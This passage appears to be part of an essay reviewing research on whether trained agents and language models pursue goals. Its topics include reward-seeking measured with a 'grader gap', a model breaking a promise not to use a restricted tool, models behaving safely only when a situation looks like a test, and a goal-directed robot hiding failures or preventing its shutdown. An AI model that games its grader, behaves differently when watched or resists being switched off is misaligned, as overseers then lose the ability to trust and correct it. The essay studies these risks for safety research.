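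In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how such preferences form. They trained agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Some agents then learned to find a second object. Afterward, the researchers tested each of 108 agents on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, placing both objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first.

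They gave each object a score and predicted each agent's choices from the difference between two scores:

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If A scores one point more than B and B one point more than C, an agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted, for about 90% of the other pairs, which object an agent would choose more often. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly coherent, although nothing in training had required them to choose between objects.

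Coherent preferences don't require a goal, as the program that always picks the longer sentence shows. These agents' preferences could come from scoring simple cues, such as two points for any cross and one for anything red. The third premise applies here, but the researchers could still partly work out how cues compete. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Features of the first object remained attractive after training on the second, and if the two objects shared a feature, the agent learned to value the second object's new feature much less.

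Brown and Young used these regularities to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. They described each agent by a few numbers and simulated how training would change them. The predictions were accurate even for types of training that they hadn't used to fit the method. They could do this without deciding whether the agents had goals or heuristics, but they first had to train many similar agents.

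### The exit and the green sign

An invented case shows how tests could separate the possibilities. A company trains robots to leave a building. In every training building, the exit is beside a green sign, and four robots learn to get out equally well:

- The exit-seeker keeps a map of what it has seen and plans a route to the exit.
- The sign-seeker keeps the same kind of map but plans a route to the sign.
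- The rule-follower has no map. It walks straight toward any green sign in view and otherwise takes the widest corridor.
- The mixed robot plans a route to the exit, but a separate heuristic makes it turn aside if it comes within five metres of a green sign.

The exit-seeker has a world model and the intended goal, the sign-seeker has a world model and the wrong goal, and the rule-follower has a small bag of heuristics. The company now tests all four in halls where the exit and the sign are both visible but far apart.

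| Robot | Open hall | Glass wall in front of the sign, with a way around | Sign three metres from the route to the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit-seeker | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| Sign-seeker | Goes to the sign | Walks around the glass to the sign | Goes to the sign |
| Rule-follower | Goes to the sign | Gets stuck at the glass | Goes to the sign |
| Mixed robot | Leaves | Leaves | Turns aside to the sign |

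The open hall separates the exit-seeker and the mixed robot from the sign-seeker and the rule-follower. The glass wall separates the sign-seeker from the rule-follower, because only a robot with some representation of the room would walk away from the sign in order to reach it. The nearby sign separates the exit-seeker from the mixed robot. These three tests are enough to distinguish every pair. Testing the robots in more buildings with the sign beside the exit would not distinguish any of them, no matter how many buildings we used.

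The exit has to be in view. If it were hidden, the exit-seeker would also go to the sign, because every exit it has seen was beside one. This would be a reasonable use of the evidence, but a researcher who recorded only where the robot went first might conclude that it had the wrong goal. The robot's next move would be more informative, because after finding no exit at the sign, the exit-seeker should search elsewhere, while the sign-seeker should stay.

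Even the test in the open hall isn't conclusive, for the reason Bellot and colleagues identified. A robot might want to leave the building but have wrongly learned that a door leads outside only if it has a green sign next to it. It would then walk past the real exit to look for a door by the sign. To find out whether the robot has this false belief or the wrong goal, the company could let it watch someone leave through the unmarked door. A robot that wants to get out should then use that door, while one that wants to reach the sign should not.

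### What the grader wants

Researchers can set a language model's goals against each other, though not by physically separating them. During reinforcement learning, a program or another model grades the model's answers, and the model learns to produce answers that score well. It may learn to do what its users and developers want, or what it predicts the grader will reward. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour.

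In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

Models can be suspicious of claims in a prompt, so the researchers changed their beliefs through training instead. They wrote fictional articles and textbook passages and trained two copies of a model on opposite versions. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in the programming language Python, and that users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then compared how often the two copies used list comprehensions:

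grader gap = rate if the grader likes them and the user does not − rate if the user likes them and the grader does not

A model that always follows the grader's preference scores 100 percentage points, and one that always follows the user's scores −100. A model that ignores both and uses list comprehensions 70% of the time scores 0. Teaching a single belief would have been less informative, because the model might have inferred that users wanted the same thing, or the articles might have made it use list comprehensions more often just by mentioning them.

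The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which was meant to increase capability and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to rise from the early versions to the late ones. When they set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the gap stayed small.

The same was true of honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without that tool. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded had much more effect on whether it kept its promise in a late version than in an early one. A good result on an honesty test may therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves when it believes that nobody is grading honesty.

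Højmark and colleagues also checked the measure on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its grading. The trained version's gap on list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed much less in a second model, which had learned this behaviour less strongly.

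These experiments come closer than CoinRun to showing that a model combines a belief with a goal. A model that skipped difficult software tests out of habit would skip them whatever it believed about graders. But a fairly simple rule, such as "find out what the grader likes and do that", could also produce a large gap. The researchers' definition also leaves open whether a model cares about the grade itself or wants it for some further purpose. Bronson Schoen, one of the researchers, doubts that current models are pursuing long-term plans, but he warns in The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug* that a model with a long-term goal could behave exactly like one that only wants to pass a test.

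*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a LessWrong post, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the same effect. The project was small and used a different model, so it doesn't refute the result for o3, but it suggests that reinforcement learning alone doesn't make every model reward-seeking.

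### Which strategies spread during training

If we knew why a trait spreads in one training run and not in another, we could predict goals before testing for them. Several papers from 2026 approach this in the way biologists study evolution. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) treats a model as a mixture of strategies and derives the push that training gives to each one:

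push = current share × (reward of this strategy − average reward)

A strategy with a 1% share and a reward 0.5 above average gets a push of 0.005. A strategy with a 50% share and a reward only 0.05 above average gets a push of 0.025. Early in training, a mediocre strategy that the model already uses often can therefore grow faster than a much better one it rarely tries.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a similar formula to real training runs. Before reinforcement learning began, Beam's developers estimated the variation in each part of the reward and used it to predict how much that part would rise, with one constant fitted on a single run. Across 318 runs, the predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79. This supports the general approach, although predicting a rise in reward is easier than predicting which goal a model will pursue.

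Training can also spread traits that it doesn't reward. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and that 60% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones contain headings. Headings then appear in 40% of all answers. If training raises the share of right answers to 75% and those two rates stay the same, headings will appear in 50% of all answers, since 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5. In experiments with small language models, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that the Price equation, which biologists use to describe such effects, tracked them very well. If no answer shows a trait at the start, training can't spread it, even if it would be useful.

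Teun van der Weij and colleagues offer a more general framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). The framework measures the training pressures that make a trait more common. Researchers can use it to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. *Physics of RL*, for example, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its toy model, reward-seeking can start very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are varied enough.

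Training strengthens a general strategy on more steps than it does a trick that works on only one kind of task. Suppose training has 100 steps, divided equally among several kinds of task. Each kind has its own trick, and the general strategy, working out what the grader wants, helps on every kind. Each step on which a strategy helps multiplies its strength by 1.1. At the start, the general strategy is a thousand times weaker than each trick.

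| Kinds of task | Growth of each trick | Growth of general strategy | General strategy's final strength relative to each trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13,781 times | 13,781 times | 0.001 |
| 2 | 117 times | 13,781 times | 0.12 |
| 4 | 11 times | 13,781 times | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.6 times | 13,781 times | 5.3 |

With one kind of task, the general strategy never catches up. With four or more, it overtakes the tricks.

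General strategies aren't necessarily bad. As a commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out, arithmetic also works across many environments, and it has nothing to do with seeking reward. In CoinRun, varying the coin's position produced the goal the designers wanted, because only the coin led to a reward wherever it was. On this reasoning, varied training favours whatever is linked to reward in all the environments, so the result depends on what developers vary. They can move a coin away from a wall, but they can't separate reward from what the grader approves, because the grader's approval determines the reward. More varied tasks should therefore reduce reliance on accidental cues like the wall or the green sign, but may make reward-seeking worse.

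### Looking inside for a goal

The fourth premise is easiest to defend for world models. Editing the board that researchers found inside OthelloGPT changed the network's moves. But in the grid-world study, editing the recovered map at a single layer had no effect on the model's moves, and the interventions on quantity comparisons could not distinguish an exact calculation from a crude one. Even the inductive bias probe gave a poor score to a network with useful knowledge of Othello.

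Finding a goal is harder. The exit-seeker and the sign-seeker both have maps that include the exit and the sign, so a probe could find both locations in both robots. Researchers would have to edit each location in a robot's map and see which edit changed its route. They would also need to do this while the exit was visible. If it were hidden, editing the sign's location would redirect both robots, because the exit-seeker uses the sign as a clue.

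The method of Richens and colleagues does not use a model's internals, so it could work on a model whose developer keeps the weights private. It also recovers how the environment changes, whereas probes usually recover only its current state. But an agent with a good model of its environment may plan badly, and then its choices may not reveal what it has learned, though a probe might.

Researchers have also begun to look for internal signs of reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that a monitor on the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. A model can be aware of its grader without aiming for its approval, so this result doesn't establish that the model was seeking reward.

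### Can many heuristics add up to a goal?

A collection of heuristics can pursue a goal for a long time, although the argument treats the two as alternatives. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) suggests describing language models by patterns of computation that particular contexts activate. One of his examples, borrowed from earlier writers, is a pattern that makes a robot grab any trash in the centre of its view.

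Suppose a cleaning robot has that pattern and a few others. It turns toward trash at the edge of its view, returns to rooms where it has often found trash, and goes to its charger when its battery is low. It could keep a building clean for years. If someone scattered more trash, the robot would pick it up, and if someone carried the robot to another floor, it would start cleaning there. It would score as highly goal-directed on measures that compare behaviour with a goal, although it has no representation of a clean building and never compares two plans.

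The rule-follower could improve in the same way. If it learned to follow a glass wall to its end, it would pass the glass test and look like the sign-seeker. The company would then need a new obstacle to tell them apart, and the rule-follower might learn a rule for that too. The theorem on general agents suggests that if the robot became good enough at a wide enough range of long tasks, its policy would contain an accurate model of its environment, no matter how many separate rules produced the policy.

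This makes the second and third premises less different than they seem. The more situations a set of heuristics covers, the better we can predict its behaviour from the goal it serves. We need to know the individual heuristics mainly for situations outside that set. If someone puts the trash inside a transparent box, a robot that plans might look for a way to open the box, while one with only these heuristics would keep grabbing at the lid.

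This also weakens the idea that a system made of heuristics can't be dangerous in a sustained way. Such a system can get around an obstacle without an explicit plan if training has taught it how to handle obstacles of that kind. It probably can't get around a completely new one, such as a safeguard unlike anything in its training.

### Which failure is worse?

If we know that a robot is a sign-seeker, we can predict that it will try to reach the sign, even in a building we have never seen. Its competence makes its behaviour easier to predict, but also makes the robot harder to stop. If we lock a door, it will look for another route, and if it knows that we can switch it off, it has a reason to prevent this.

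To predict what a model with the wrong goal will do, we also have to know which wrong goal it has. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that if training can produce reward-seekers, it can probably also produce models with several similar motives, which carry different risks. A model that cares only about its score on the current task might do nothing unusual when nobody is grading it, while one that wants to influence its future training might accept a low score now.

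Heuristic failures are harder to foresee. Even researchers who had identified most of the important neurons in a model's arithmetic would have struggled to predict which problems the model would get wrong. But a rule-follower stuck at the glass doesn't look for a way around the people who come to move it. Its mistakes don't serve a common goal, so they are less likely to add up to one large effect.

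They can still be serious. One wrong action may cause a disaster, and thousands of copies of a model will make the same mistake if they all encounter the same cue. Shortcuts can also persist. In four test environments, *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that language models learned shortcuts such as behaving safely only when a situation looked like a test. Sometimes a model's ordinary score stayed the same or improved as its shortcut became more common. Some shortcuts became harder to remove, and some spread through further training. We could not tell which of these problems a model had from its error-incoherence, the share of its errors that is random.

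Suppose a company will use a robot in 1,000 unfamiliar buildings. If the robot is a rule-follower that fails in the 1% of buildings where its cues are misleading, the company should expect 10 failures. If the robot instead has a 99% chance of being an exit-seeker, which never fails, and a 1% chance of being a sign-seeker, which always fails, the expected number of failures is still 10, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000.

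The better choice depends on what the company can do after the first failure. If it can recognise a sign-seeker and switch it off at once, the expected number of failures falls from 10 to 0.01. The company learns much less from a rule-follower's first failure, since a different cue may cause the next one. But if the sign-seeker can hide its failure or prevent the company from switching it off, the expected number stays at 10, and all 1,000 failures may serve the same goal.
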